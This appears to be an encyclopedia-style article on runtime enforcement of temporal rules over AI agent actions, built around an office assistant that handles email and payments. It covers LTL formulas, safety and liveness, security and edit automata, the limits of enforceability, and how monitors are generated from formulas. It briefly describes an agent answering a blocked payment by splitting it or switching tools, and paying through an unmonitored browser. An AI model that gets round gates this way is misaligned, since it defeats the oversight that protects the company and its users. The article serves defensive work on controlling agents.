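# Runtime enforcement of temporal safety rules over sequences of AI agent actions

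## Action traces, temporal rules, and the difference between safety and liveness

Runtime enforcement means checking a program against written rules while it runs, and intervening before it breaks one. The technique comes from computer security and program verification. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email, paying an invoice or editing a file. Some rules for agents concern one action at a time, such as a ban on deleting a certain folder. Temporal rules concern the order, timing or number of actions. For example, a rule might require someone to approve an invoice before the agent pays it. A checker that looks only at the payment cannot detect a violation of this rule.

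### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle that repeats until the task ends. The language model reads the user's request and proposes an action, usually a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a transfer of a certain amount to a certain recipient. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses along with what it has already read to decide what to do next. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the model's reasoning has external effects only through these calls. This makes the boundary between model and tools a natural place for a checker.

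Ordinary software can instead be proved correct before anyone runs it. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) does this for a producer that puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and a consumer that takes them out. The proof represents both processes as flowcharts, attaches a logical assertion to every arc, and checks at each node that if the assertions hold before a step, they also hold after it. The number of messages therefore stays between 0 and b, however the steps of the two processes interleave. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) states the principle for any system that moves in discrete steps, described by a set of states, an initial state, and a transition relation that specifies which states can follow each state. If a property holds in the initial state and every transition preserves it, then it holds throughout the execution.

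The method needs the transition relation, and nobody has one for a language-model agent in a form that would support such a proof. A very large neural network produces the agent's next action, which depends on emails and web pages that may not have existed when the developer released the agent. Even for conventional programs, proof in advance becomes exponentially harder as the program grows. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) gives this as a main reason for monitoring a program's current run instead.

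Some agents acquire new tools during a run. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that if these tools are written in a general-purpose programming language, no procedure can distinguish all the harmful ones from the harmless ones on arrival. For any program and input, one can build a tool that simulates the program on that input and attempts a forbidden effect if and only if the simulation halts. An exact vetting procedure could therefore decide whether arbitrary programs halt, which is impossible. A cautious procedure can still reject every harmful tool if it also rejects some harmless ones, while a check at the moment of the attempted effect does not need to predict what the tool will do.

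### Traces, policies and gates

An agent's trace is the ordered record of its actions and their results, and a prefix is the part recorded so far. A policy is the set of rules to enforce, written in a language that a machine can check. The rules are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an action, its result or the recorded history. A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether the agent has violated the policy.

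Cassar distinguishes monitors that only flag violations from enforcers, which sit between a system and the outside world and act before a violation takes place. The distinction matters because reporting a violation is of limited use once the money has gone. This section focuses on one kind of enforcer, the gate, which is a monitor placed before execution. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as receiving the history of executed actions and the next proposed action. The gate then allows the proposed action, substitutes another, or blocks it, in which case it has no external effect.

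An office assistant that handles email and payments will serve as the example throughout. It extends one of Ray's, and it works under five rules:

- **R1.** No payment without earlier approval of the same invoice.
- **R2.** Payments in a day stay under a cap.
- **R3.** The assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access.
- **R4.** A receipt eventually follows every payment.
- **R5.** No confidential content leaves the company.

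Suppose the trace so far is approve(17), pay(17, €400), pay(18, €250), receipt(17), where approve(17) means that the agent requested approval for invoice 17 and received it. The third action broke R1, since nobody had approved invoice 18, although each of the four actions would look unremarkable in isolation. Invoice 18 also lacks the receipt that R4 requires, but one may still arrive.

### Saying it in temporal logic

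English leaves too much open for a machine to check, and the usual remedy is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences. A formula of LTL holds or fails at a position in the trace. Four operators do most of the work:

- **G p** (always): from this position on, p holds at every position.
- **F p** (eventually): p holds at this position or at some later one.
- **p U q** (until): q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that.
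- **p S q** (since): q held at some position up to now, and p has held at every position after it, the present one included.

Pnueli introduced G and F to computer science to reason about programs, and deliberately left out operators for the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, the older operators until and since come from Hans Kamp's 1968 doctoral dissertation, and the version of LTL now standard in computer science has always, until and X ("at the next position"), but no past operators. F q abbreviates "true until q". Similarly, "true since q" means that q has happened at least once, and can be written "once q".

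With the past operator "once", R1 becomes G (pay → once approve), which means that whenever the assistant pays, approval has occurred. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995), in *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past*, argue for past operators using a rule of the same form, that no problem ever occurs without a cause. Past operators are not strictly necessary, because any formula that uses them can be replaced by one that doesn't and that gives the same verdict on the sequence as a whole. For R1 the replacement is ¬(¬approve U (pay ∧ ¬approve)), which is easy to get wrong. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen first print a shorter version, corresponding to ¬(¬approve U pay), and correct it in a footnote because it also rejects a sequence in which approval and payment occur at the same position. The past form is also convenient for a gate, because everything it refers to is already on record.

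R3 is G (revoke → G ¬send). The revocation comes from the user, so the record has to include it as well as the assistant's actions. If the user can also restore access, the rule can be written with the since operator, S, as G (send → ¬(¬restore S revoke)). This means that whenever the assistant sends something, access has been restored after any earlier revocation. R4 is G (pay → F receipt), which matches one of Pnueli's examples almost symbol for symbol.

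R2 is harder to express because LTL has no arithmetic. The gate can keep a running total and use it to evaluate a predicate, "this payment keeps today's total under the cap", so that the rule reduces to G (pay → undercap). Xiao and colleagues handle counts and sums this way, evaluating each comparison at its own position so that the logic needs no arithmetic. Ray's version of the cap applies to each recipient separately and takes the date from a trusted clock rather than from the agent.

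R1 and R4 have a similar problem. The symbols *pay* and *approve* include no invoice number, so on the trace above, the approval of invoice 17 would permit payment of invoice 18, and the receipt for 17 would count for both payments. Writing a copy of the formula for each invoice is tolerable if the invoices are known in advance. Otherwise, the policy needs variables that range over data, which metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) provides along with time limits.

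LTL originally described programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, so its traces are infinite. An agent's session ends, so its trace is finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi worked out what changes when the same formulas apply to finite traces. Some formulas become less useful; G F p means that p recurs forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace both G F p and F G p mean only that p holds at the last position. R4, G (pay → F receipt), still requires a receipt for each payment before the session ends. X p ("next p") is false at the last position because no position follows it, so a rule that the next action after a payment must be a log entry fails if the session ends at the payment. A weak next, which is true at the last position, avoids this. Current work such as *Formal Explanations for Linear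 Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) includes it among the usual abbreviations.

### Safety and liveness

R4 differs from the first three rules in more than notation. Lamport's 1977 paper distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that a program never halts with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually halts.

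*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this precise. It defines a property as a set of infinite sequences and treats an execution that terminates as repeating its final state forever. Let P be a property.

- P is a *safety* property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix such that no continuation of that prefix lies in P.
- P is a *liveness* property if every finite prefix whatsoever has some continuation that lies in P.

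A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property, by contrast, can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of actions. The "good thing" it requires can consist of infinitely many events, as when a process must keep making progress.

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "p until q" forbids any event other than p before the first q, which is safety, and requires that q eventually occur, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every sequence except those that are in C but not in P. Every sequence in P is in both C and L, and any sequence in both must be in P. If L were not a liveness property,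 some finite prefix would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in C but not in P. Removing them from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of C.

C is the half of the theorem's split that is useful for a gate. It is the strongest safety requirement that follows from the original rule. If a company requires approval before every payment and a receipt after it, that rule splits into R1 and R4.

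*Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) added a mechanical test for properties given as Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite diagram of states and labelled arrows that accepts an infinite sequence if the sequence can follow a path that visits designated accepting states infinitely often. The test deletes every state from which no path leads to an accepting state, then marks all remaining states as accepting. The property is a safety property if the modified automaton accepts the same sequences as the original, and a liveness property if it accepts every sequence.

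For a single invoice, R1 needs two states, "unapproved" and "approved", and "unapproved" has no arrow for a payment. Both states are already accepting, so marking every state as accepting changes nothing, which makes R1 a safety rule. In 2000 Schneider made automata of this sort, which reject a sequence only when an arrow is missing, into a general model of security monitors. R4 also needs two states, "nothing owed" and "receipt owed", but only "nothing owed" is accepting. If "receipt owed" is marked as accepting too, every sequence passes, so R4 is a liveness rule.

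R2 and R3 are safety properties by definition. The payment that brings the day's total to the cap violates R2, and the first message after revocation violates R3. In each case, a gate can prevent the violation by refusing that one action. No single action completes a violation of R4. After a payment without a receipt, the rule is what Xiao and colleagues describe as currently but not permanently violated, and the verdict becomes final only when the session closes. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property but doesn't help the gate much. "A receipt within 24 hours" is permanently violated once 24 hours pass without a receipt, and a gate cannot stop time from passing.

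### The rule about confidential content

R5 also has the form of a safety rule, since it requires that no message sent outside ever contains confidential content. Its predicate is hard to check because whether text is confidential depends on its meaning, which can't be determined by comparing strings or numbers. Ray's assistant has a similar rule that bans emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Ray leaves that test to a judge, a language model or classifier that can raise false alarms or miss violations.

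R5 also depends on data flow. Suppose the assistant opens a salary file at step 3 and writes to a supplier at step 9. The message is a leak if its text derives from the file, and a paraphrase can derive from the file without sharing a phrase with it. A trace that records only which tools ran, and with what arguments, is not enough to determine whether the message is a leak. The temporal part of R5 is therefore easier to check than the data flow, and a gate can enforce the rule only as well as its predicates track the meaning and origin of the text.

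### What the guarantee has to cover

Enforcing a rule without understanding the model's strategy requires a guarantee that holds whatever actions the model proposes. Ray's definitions use streams, where a stream is any sequence of proposed actions. A gate is sound if, for every stream, the actions that execute never violate the policy. It is transparent if it leaves every compliant stream unaltered at each step. Cassar's account of transparency is slightly looser and lets an enforcer replace good behaviour with something equivalent. Both conditions are needed, because a gate that blocks every action is sound for R1 to R3 but prevents the agent from doing any work.

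"Every stream" includes proposals from a model that is competent, confused, following instructions an attacker planted in an email, or deliberately working against the rules. It also covers the model's reactions to the gate's refusals, a complication specific to agents. An assistant whose payment the gate has blocked may split the sum into smaller payments or try another tool, and the guarantee still applies because those actions are also part of some stream. An error rate measured on past sessions carries over less easily, because those sessions contain no reactions to the gate.

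The definition assumes nothing about the model, but it does assume that every action that matters passes through the gate and that the record the gate consults is accurate. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* states explicitly that a monitor cannot enforce rules on behaviour it cannot observe. If the assistant can pay an invoice through a web browser that the gate does not cover, R1 holds only for the payment tool.

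## What a monitor can enforce by watching events, 2000 to 2013

A gate that intercepts every action and keeps an accurate record still cannot enforce every rule. R4, the rule about receipts, already looked doubtful because no single action completes a violation of it. Between 2000 and 2013, computer security researchers worked out the limits of monitors for untrusted programs, such as code that a web browser downloads and runs. Most of their results also apply to agents, because the results depend on very few assumptions about the program being monitored.

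### Security automata

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program, the target, step by step and terminate it when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and operating-system access checks work this way. Compilers and theorem provers instead analyze the program's text, which gives them information about executions other than the current one. Like Schneider's monitors, a gate for a language-model agent can observe only the current execution.

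Schneider specifies policies with *security automata*. Each has a set of states, some of them initial, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and input symbol. The automaton rejects a sequence as soon as it has no transition for the next symbol. One of Schneider's examples prohibits sending messages after reading a file. In the initial state, "no file read", the automaton has a transition for every step. Reading a file takes it to the state "file read", where it has a transition for every step except sending a message.

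Diagrams become impractical when a rule depends on data, so Schneider also stores the state in variables and writes each transition as a condition followed by an update. R1, which requires approval before payment, needs one variable, the set A of approved invoices. A starts empty, and there are three transitions:

- approve(i) → add i to A
- pay(i), if i is in A → no change
- any action other than approve or pay → no change

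In the trace from the previous section, approve(17) puts 17 into A, so pay(17, €400) matches the second line. Then pay(18, €250) matches no line, and the monitor stops the assistant before it makes that payment.

R1, R2 and R3 can each have their own automaton, because a monitor can run several side by side and stop the target if any of them rejects. Terminating the whole session is drastic, and a gate for an agent would more naturally refuse the action and let the agent try something else. Schneider considered this variant and concluded that allowing it as an alternative to termination makes no additional policies enforceable.

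The target must not be able to alter the automaton's state. If the target is an agent that can edit files, the set A can't be stored in a file it can write to. The overhead of monitoring depends mainly on how often the target produces a symbol. Schneider warns that checking every machine instruction could add a lot of overhead, but an agent's tool calls are rare by comparison.

### Why a halting monitor enforces only safety properties

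Schneider defines a policy very broadly, as a yes-or-no test on the set of all executions that a target can produce. The argument then derives three conditions on any policy that a halting monitor can enforce:

1. The monitor observes one execution, so its decision can depend only on that execution. There must be a test p on single executions such that a target satisfies the policy exactly when all its executions pass p.
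2. The monitor cannot use the future. Suppose a finite execution fails p, but some continuation of it would pass. The target might stop before it gets any further, so the monitor has to prevent the finite execution, and the good continuation is lost with it. For an enforceable policy, then, every continuation of a failing finite execution must also fail.
3. The monitor has to reject at some definite time. If an infinite execution fails p, some finite prefix of it must already fail.

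Any execution that fails p therefore has a finite prefix that fails p, and every continuation of that prefix also fails. This is the definition of a safety property, except that finite executions count as complete, because a target may stop at any time.

R4 does not meet the condition about the future. A session that ends right after a payment violates R4, but adding a receipt would make it comply. A halting monitor could prevent the violation only by blocking every payment. Schneider gives a similar example of an online seller. Once a customer has paid, the automaton has transitions only for delivering the service, but the seller can still stop without delivering it.

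When a monitor cannot enforce a policy, it can enforce a stricter one instead, because any execution that satisfies the stricter policy also satisfies the original. But it will also stop some executions that comply with the original, and in the extreme case the stricter policy forbids everything.

### Edit automata

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, gave the monitor powers beyond halting the target. An *edit automaton* reads the target's actions one by one and can suppress an action, insert actions of its own, or terminate the target. The sequence of executed actions can therefore differ from the sequence the target proposed.

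Soundness still requires every executed sequence to comply with the policy. Transparency applies in its looser form, which requires a compliant sequence of proposed actions to lead to an equivalent sequence of executed actions. "Equivalent" may mean identical or, for example, identical apart from the order of unrelated actions.

An edit automaton can enforce R4 on sessions that end. It puts each payment in a queue, along with everything the assistant proposes afterwards, and executes the queue when no receipt is outstanding:

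| Proposed action | Executed now | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| approve(17) | approve(17) | empty |
| pay(17, €400) | nothing | pay(17) |
| email a colleague | nothing | pay(17), email |
| receipt(17) | pay(17), email, receipt(17) | empty |
| pay(18, €250) | nothing | pay(18) |
| session ends | nothing | pay(18), discarded |

Every payment that executes has a receipt, so the automaton is sound for R4. If the assistant had not proposed the second payment, its session would have complied, and the automaton would have executed every action in the original order, though later.

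The same method works for any rule on finite sessions if a program can test the rule and doing nothing complies with it. After each new action, the automaton checks whether everything executed so far plus the queue complies, and executes the queue if it does. This extends enforcement well beyond safety properties, but only because the automaton may delay actions. Under Ray's stricter definition of transparency, which rules out any delay, suppressing and inserting actions does not extend enforcement beyond safety properties. If a policy P is not a safety property, some sequence violates P even though each of its finite prefixes has a compliant continuation. The enforcer must let each action through immediately because the stream may still turn out to comply, so the whole violating sequence executes.

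Even a queue can fail on sessions that run indefinitely. Suppose the assistant always makes the next payment before the previous one's receipt arrives: pay(1), pay(2), receipt(1), pay(3), receipt(2), and so on. Every payment gets its receipt, but at least one is always outstanding, so the automaton never executes anything. A different automaton could queue each payment separately and execute it with its own receipt. This changes the order to pay(1), receipt(1), pay(2), receipt(2), which is acceptable only if the looser notion of equivalence allows it.

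Soundness and transparency also don't determine how a monitor should handle a session that violates the rule. If the assistant pays invoice 18 without a receipt and then does an hour of unrelated work, the automaton in the table discards both the payment and the work. An automaton that drops only the payment is equally sound, and most users would prefer it. Cassar objects that edit automata leave such choices to the policy writer, who must decide which property should hold and also work out by hand where to suppress or insert actions.

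### Which actions can wait

In the theory, an action is a symbol and a queue can hold any symbol. In an office, an email can wait in an outbox, an edit can go into a copy of the file, and a payment can wait for the end-of-day batch. These delays are harmless as long as the assistant doesn't need the result to continue. Queuing a web search makes no sense, because the assistant proposed it to read the results.

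Payments are in between. If the assistant can write the receipt from information it already has, the gate can report that the payment is queued and hold it until the receipt is written. If the receipt must include the bank's confirmation number, or if the supplier issues it after the money arrives, the receipt can't be produced until the payment goes through, so the queue blocks every payment, much as the halting monitor did. Insertion helps if the receipt is an entry in the company's own ledger, because the gate can let the payment through and write the entry itself.

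Another option is to pay at once and reclaim the money if no receipt arrives. Cassar calls this adaptation rather than enforcement, because the monitor limits the damage after the violation has happened. Ray's 2026 theory of gates starts from the fact that many of an agent's actions cannot be delayed or undone.

Delay also affects R2 and R3. A payment queued at 23:50 and released at 00:10 counts towards the next day's cap, and a queued email may go out after the user has revoked the assistant's access. The gate therefore has to check both rules when the assistant proposes an action and again when the gate executes it.

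### What a monitor can compute and remember

Schneider's three conditions are necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider add a condition, which they credit to Viswanathan, that a program must be able to decide, for any finite execution, whether it passes the test p. R1 to R3 meet this condition because they need only lookups and addition. A rule that lets the assistant start a script only if the script will eventually finish fails it, because no program can decide for every script whether it will finish.

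Hamlen and colleagues then show that some policies meet all four conditions, yet no monitor can enforce them. One reason is that the monitor's own intervention may violate the policy. If a monitor can only terminate the target, it can't enforce a rule that the target must perform some action before terminating. For the office assistant, such a rule might be that no session may end without a summary for the user. A gate that can insert actions could enforce this rule by writing a short summary itself.

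Another reason is that a monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. A monitor can easily detect the first program using the resource after its announcement, but by then both programs may be using it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the announcement whenever the program might use the resource again, and no general procedure can determine that from the program's text. The same difficulty would arise if one agent declared that it had finished with a shared document and a second agent began editing it.

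Memory also limits what a monitor can enforce. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which may require storing an ever larger number. He expects real policies to need only modest storage. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, restricted the kind of information a monitor keeps rather than the amount. His *shallow history automaton* remembers which events it has already allowed, but not their order or how often each occurred.

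An automaton that records only the set of events that have occurred is strictly weaker than a security automaton. Fong proves this with a policy over four events that allows only the sequences abcd and badc and their prefixes. The automaton is in the same state, {a, b}, after ab and after ba. To permit both sequences, it must allow both c and d from that state. It therefore accepts abdc, which the policy forbids.

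Several established policies need only this. The Chinese Wall policy bars a consultant who has seen one client's files from opening the files of that client's competitor. Another policy classifies programs by what they have done so far. Under it, a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

Fong's distinction also separates the assistant's rules. For R1, the set of past events is enough, because the gate only has to check whether it contains approve(17). If revocation is permanent, the set is also enough for R3. If the user can restore access, the gate has to track the order of events, because the set {revoke, restore} doesn't show which came last. For R2, the set is enough only if each payment is recorded as a distinct event, because a set counts identical payments once.

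### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Schneider noted that no monitor can limit how many seconds anyone waits for a resource, for the same reason that a gate cannot enforce a deadline for receipts.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012, with a journal version in 2013), turned this observation into an exact condition. They divide events into *controllable* events, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* events, which it can record but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable. They compare two rules with time limits:

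- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units.
- A delivery must follow every request within 3 time units, unless the system stops first.

A monitor can enforce the rule about logins. It can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can count the ticks and refuse any login that comes too soon. It can't enforce the rule about deliveries. A request followed by three ticks still complies, so the monitor has to accept it. The fourth tick then violates the rule, and the monitor can't prevent a tick.

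Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. First, every trace that violates the policy has a finite prefix that has no compliant continuation and ends in an event the monitor can control, rather than only observe. Second, a program can decide which finite traces still have a compliant continuation. Third, the empty trace complies. This last condition is needed because a monitor cannot prevent a session in which nothing has happened yet.

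By this test, R1 and R2 remain enforceable because the payment that would break them is controllable. R3 has the same form as the login rule. The gate can't prevent the user from revoking access, but it can block every message that the assistant tries to send afterwards. The rule "a receipt within 24 hours" fails the test in the same way as the delivery rule, but "a receipt within five actions" passes because the gate can refuse a fifth action that isn't the receipt. Schneider had noted that counting steps instead of seconds has this effect. But the gate may satisfy the rule by freezing the session, with no receipt ever written.

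Most results of an agent's tool calls are also only observable. For example, the gate cannot exactly enforce a rule that at most three bank transfers may fail in a day, because it can prevent an attempt but not a failure, and a fourth attempt after three failures might succeed. It can enforce the stricter rule that nobody attempts another transfer that day after three failures.

Undoing actions has a similar problem. Basin and colleagues consider a policy that requires a system to reverse its previous steps one by one after any failure before it continues. A monitor could enforce this policy if it could prevent failures, but in practice it can't stop a second failure from occurring halfway through the reversal.

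For some policy languages, a program can decide whether a given rule is enforceable. Basin and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for rules in LTL, so it needs memory polynomial in the length of the rule, but known methods may take exponential time. Adding time limits to the rules makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory may also grow exponentially. No algorithm can decide enforceability for every policy given as a pushdown automaton, which has an unbounded stack and can describe the reversal policy above.

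### Why one trace cannot show a leak

R5, the rule about confidential content, poses a different problem because a single trace doesn't show whether a message depends on that content. Suppose the assistant opens the salary file and then offers a supplier €5,000 for an order. The supplier learns nothing about the salaries if the assistant would have offered €5,000 whatever they were, but learns something if the offer depends on them, even though the message never mentions a salary. The trace contains only one version of the file, so it fits both cases.

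Security researchers call the relevant requirement *noninterference*. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains it as a relation between executions, where all executions whose inputs differ only in the secrets must look the same to an outside observer. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes such requirements. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces belong to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of the system's traces is one of those sets. Some hyperproperties don't involve secrets. For example, a system may be required to keep its average response time over all executions below one second, in which case a slow execution is acceptable as long as enough others are fast.

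Noninterference therefore fails the condition that Schneider's argument starts from, that a policy must be expressible as a test on single executions. Language models add a further difficulty because they usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the salary file is the same. Clarkson and Schneider include a version for systems of this kind, *generalized noninterference*, which requires that for any two traces of the system, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. This is a weak guarantee for an agent. An assistant could satisfy it while offering €5,000 in 99% of runs with one payroll and in 1% of runs with another, even though the supplier could infer a lot about the payroll from the offer.

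Blocking actions can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. Removing all executions except those that output the secret bit makes the program reveal the secret, although every remaining execution was possible before. Removing executions cannot make a set violate a trace property, because it cannot add a bad execution. A gate that read the salary file and blocked offers that didn't fit the payroll could make the assistant leak information from that file in the same way.

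Hiding the secret from the target avoids the problem. Hamlen and colleagues consider a policy that a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain file did not exist. A monitor cannot enforce this policy, even by running the program in parallel with and without the file, because two runs can be equivalent without matching step by step, and the monitor might have to wait indefinitely to learn whether they are. But rewriting the program so that every directory listing omits the file does enforce it. The software around an agent can similarly filter the results of tool calls, though this does not help if the assistant needs the salary file for its work.

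In that case, the usual solution is to enforce a stricter trace property. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that implies its absence. For R5, the obvious candidate is the rule from Schneider's first automaton, that nothing may be sent after a confidential file has been opened: G (send → ¬once readconfidential). A shallow history automaton is enough for the gate to enforce this from a single trace. An outsider may still infer that the assistant has opened a confidential file when it suddenly stops sending, but not what the file contains.

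The substitute blocks a lot of legitimate work. An assistant that opened the salary file at step 3 can't tell a supplier the delivery date at step 9. Taint tracking, which some later agent systems use, blocks less legitimate work by recording which data each message derives from. The substitute also depends on a definition of "send" that covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some ways may be well hidden. For an agent, a web search is one such way, because the query text leaves the company.

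## Turning temporal formulas into monitors, 2001 to 2020

Schneider's method needs a correct automaton for every rule. Writing automata by hand is slow, and the result may not match the formula the rule's author intended. In the early 2000s, researchers began to generate monitors from formulas automatically. *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae* (Roşu and Havelund, 2001) gave an algorithm that turns an LTL formula into a program for checking that formula on a finite trace. This work was part of a NASA project on testing software too large to prove correct. The project's developers accepted that they would examine only the runs that actually occurred.

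### One bit per subformula

A year later, Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, described a simple method for formulas about the past. It works because the value of a past operator depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier:

- **once p** is true now if p is true now, or if "once p" was true one step ago.
- **p S q** is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p S q" was true one step ago.

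The monitor therefore keeps one bit for each subformula. When an event arrives, it computes the new bits from the smallest subformulas up to the whole formula, without rereading the trace.

For the office assistant, R1 and R3 combine into one formula, using the version of R3 in which the user can restore access: G ((pay → once approve) ∧ (send → ¬(¬restore S revoke))). Two bits carry over from step to step. Bit A stands for "once approve", and bit V stands for "¬restore S revoke", meaning that the user has revoked access and not restored it since. The update rules are:

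- A becomes 1 if the event is approve, and otherwise keeps its value.
- V becomes 1 if the event is revoke, becomes 0 if the event is restore, and otherwise keeps its value.

Both bits start at 0. A payment violates the formula if A is 0, and a message violates it if V is 1.

| Step | Event | A | V | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay | 0 | 0 | violates R1 |
| 2 | approve | 1 | 0 | complies |
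| 3 | revoke | 1 | 1 | complies |
| 4 | send | 1 | 1 | violates R3 |
| 5 | restore | 1 | 0 | complies |
| 6 | send | 1 | 0 | complies |

The messages at steps 4 and 6 are the same event and get different verdicts because V has changed in between.

The running time is proportional to the trace length times the formula size. The simplest version stores two bits per subformula, one for the current step and one for the previous step. Havelund and Roşu reduce this to one bit per temporal operator, since the monitor can recompute everything else. Their example has nine subformulas but needs only three stored bits. The assistant's formula needs two bits, however long the session lasts.

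Evaluating the predicates can take a lot of computation, so Havelund and Roşu rearrange the generated code to evaluate a predicate only when the verdict depends on it. This saves little when the predicate compares two numbers, but it matters for R5, where a language model may have to judge whether a text is confidential. A gate can first check whether the action sends anything and call the model only if it does.

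The method's handling of the first state does not carry over to agents. A NASA monitor might start in the middle of a program's run, so Havelund and Roşu treat the first recorded state as though it had always held. Under a rule against two payments in a row, an assistant whose first action was a payment would violate the rule, because the monitor would behave as if another payment had come before it. A gate that records the whole session should instead treat every predicate as false before the first action.

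Restricting rules to the past does not exclude any safety property. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that the safety properties are exactly the "always past" properties, which require every prefix of a trace to pass some test.

### Verdicts about an unfinished trace

R4 requires that a receipt eventually follow every payment. It is not a safety property, so it has no "always past" form. Other rules have one but are easier to write with future operators. A monitor for formulas with future operators has to give a verdict on a trace that is still growing.

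Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two verdicts are too few for this. They use three:

- **True**, if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula.
- **False**, if no infinite continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive**, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

Their example comes from C++ programs, where a thread that starts before the program has finished initializing may use resources that do not exist yet. The rule is ¬spawn U init. The verdict is inconclusive until either initialization finishes or a thread starts. It then becomes true if initialization came first and false if a thread did, whatever happens later.

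To build the monitor, Bauer and colleagues run the following procedure on both the formula and its negation:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. Much as in Alpern and Schneider's test for safety, delete the states from which the automaton can no longer accept any infinite sequence, and mark the rest as accepting. On finite sequences, the result accepts exactly the prefixes that still have a satisfying continuation.
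3. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each prefix leads to a single state.

The monitor runs the two resulting automata side by side. If the automaton for the formula rejects the prefix, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the verdict is false. If the automaton for the negation rejects it, no continuation can violate the formula, so the verdict is true. If both accept, the verdict is inconclusive.

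The monitor gives its verdict at the earliest possible event, sometimes before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose revocation is permanent and the company adds a rule that the assistant may not write receipts after the user revokes its access. If the user revokes access between a payment and its receipt, no continuation can satisfy both this rule and R4. A monitor for the combined formula reports the violation at the revocation. Separate monitors for the two rules would stay inconclusive, because each rule could still be satisfied on its own. Running one monitor per rule, which works well for R1 to R3, can therefore delay a verdict. In this case, even the early verdict comes too late for a gate, because a gate cannot stop the user from revoking access. It would have had to block the payment.

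Giving verdicts early can require a much larger monitor. Step 1 can make the automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 3 can add a second exponential increase. Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that some formulas need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size. Their implementation skips step 3 and tracks the set of states that the smaller automaton could be in, which avoids the second increase but requires more work at each event. For rules as short as the assistant's, neither the monitor's size nor the extra work is a concern.

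### Four verdicts, and rules that never get one

The verdict on R4 is inconclusive throughout every session, so a three-valued monitor gives no warning that a receipt is missing. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, another 2007 paper, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split the inconclusive verdict in two, according to whether the formula would hold if the trace ended now. R4 is "possibly false" while a payment lacks its receipt and "possibly true" otherwise. The monitor runs the three-valued automaton alongside a second automaton that evaluates the formula on the finite trace. The contracts that Xiao and colleagues compile into automata for agents use the same four verdicts.

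Neither version can give a final verdict on R4 while the session is open. After any prefix, however many payments and receipts it contains, the assistant might write every outstanding receipt and keep doing so, or it might stop writing receipts for good. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation of it can produce a verdict of true or false, and they call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. Every prefix is ugly for R4, including the empty one, so R4 is not monitorable.

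All safety properties are monitorable, and so are all properties that, whenever they hold, can be confirmed from a finite prefix. Bauer and colleagues use the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p to show that some other properties are monitorable too. If p means that the assistant reads a file, q that it searches the web, and r that the user replies, the formula requires the assistant to only read and search until the user replies, or to read files forever. The formula is monitorable because, at every point before a verdict, a reply would make it true and a payment, for example, would make it false. But the monitor never reaches a verdict if the assistant searches forever, which violates the formula, or reads forever, which satisfies it, because monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible.

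Monitorability is also a poor guide to whether a gate can enforce a rule, because detecting that a rule has been satisfied does not help prevent a violation. Its practical use is to catch rules that would run for months without producing a verdict. Monic, a tool Chen and colleagues presented in 2020, tests formulas for monitorability, so policy authors can find such rules in advance.

### Rules with variables

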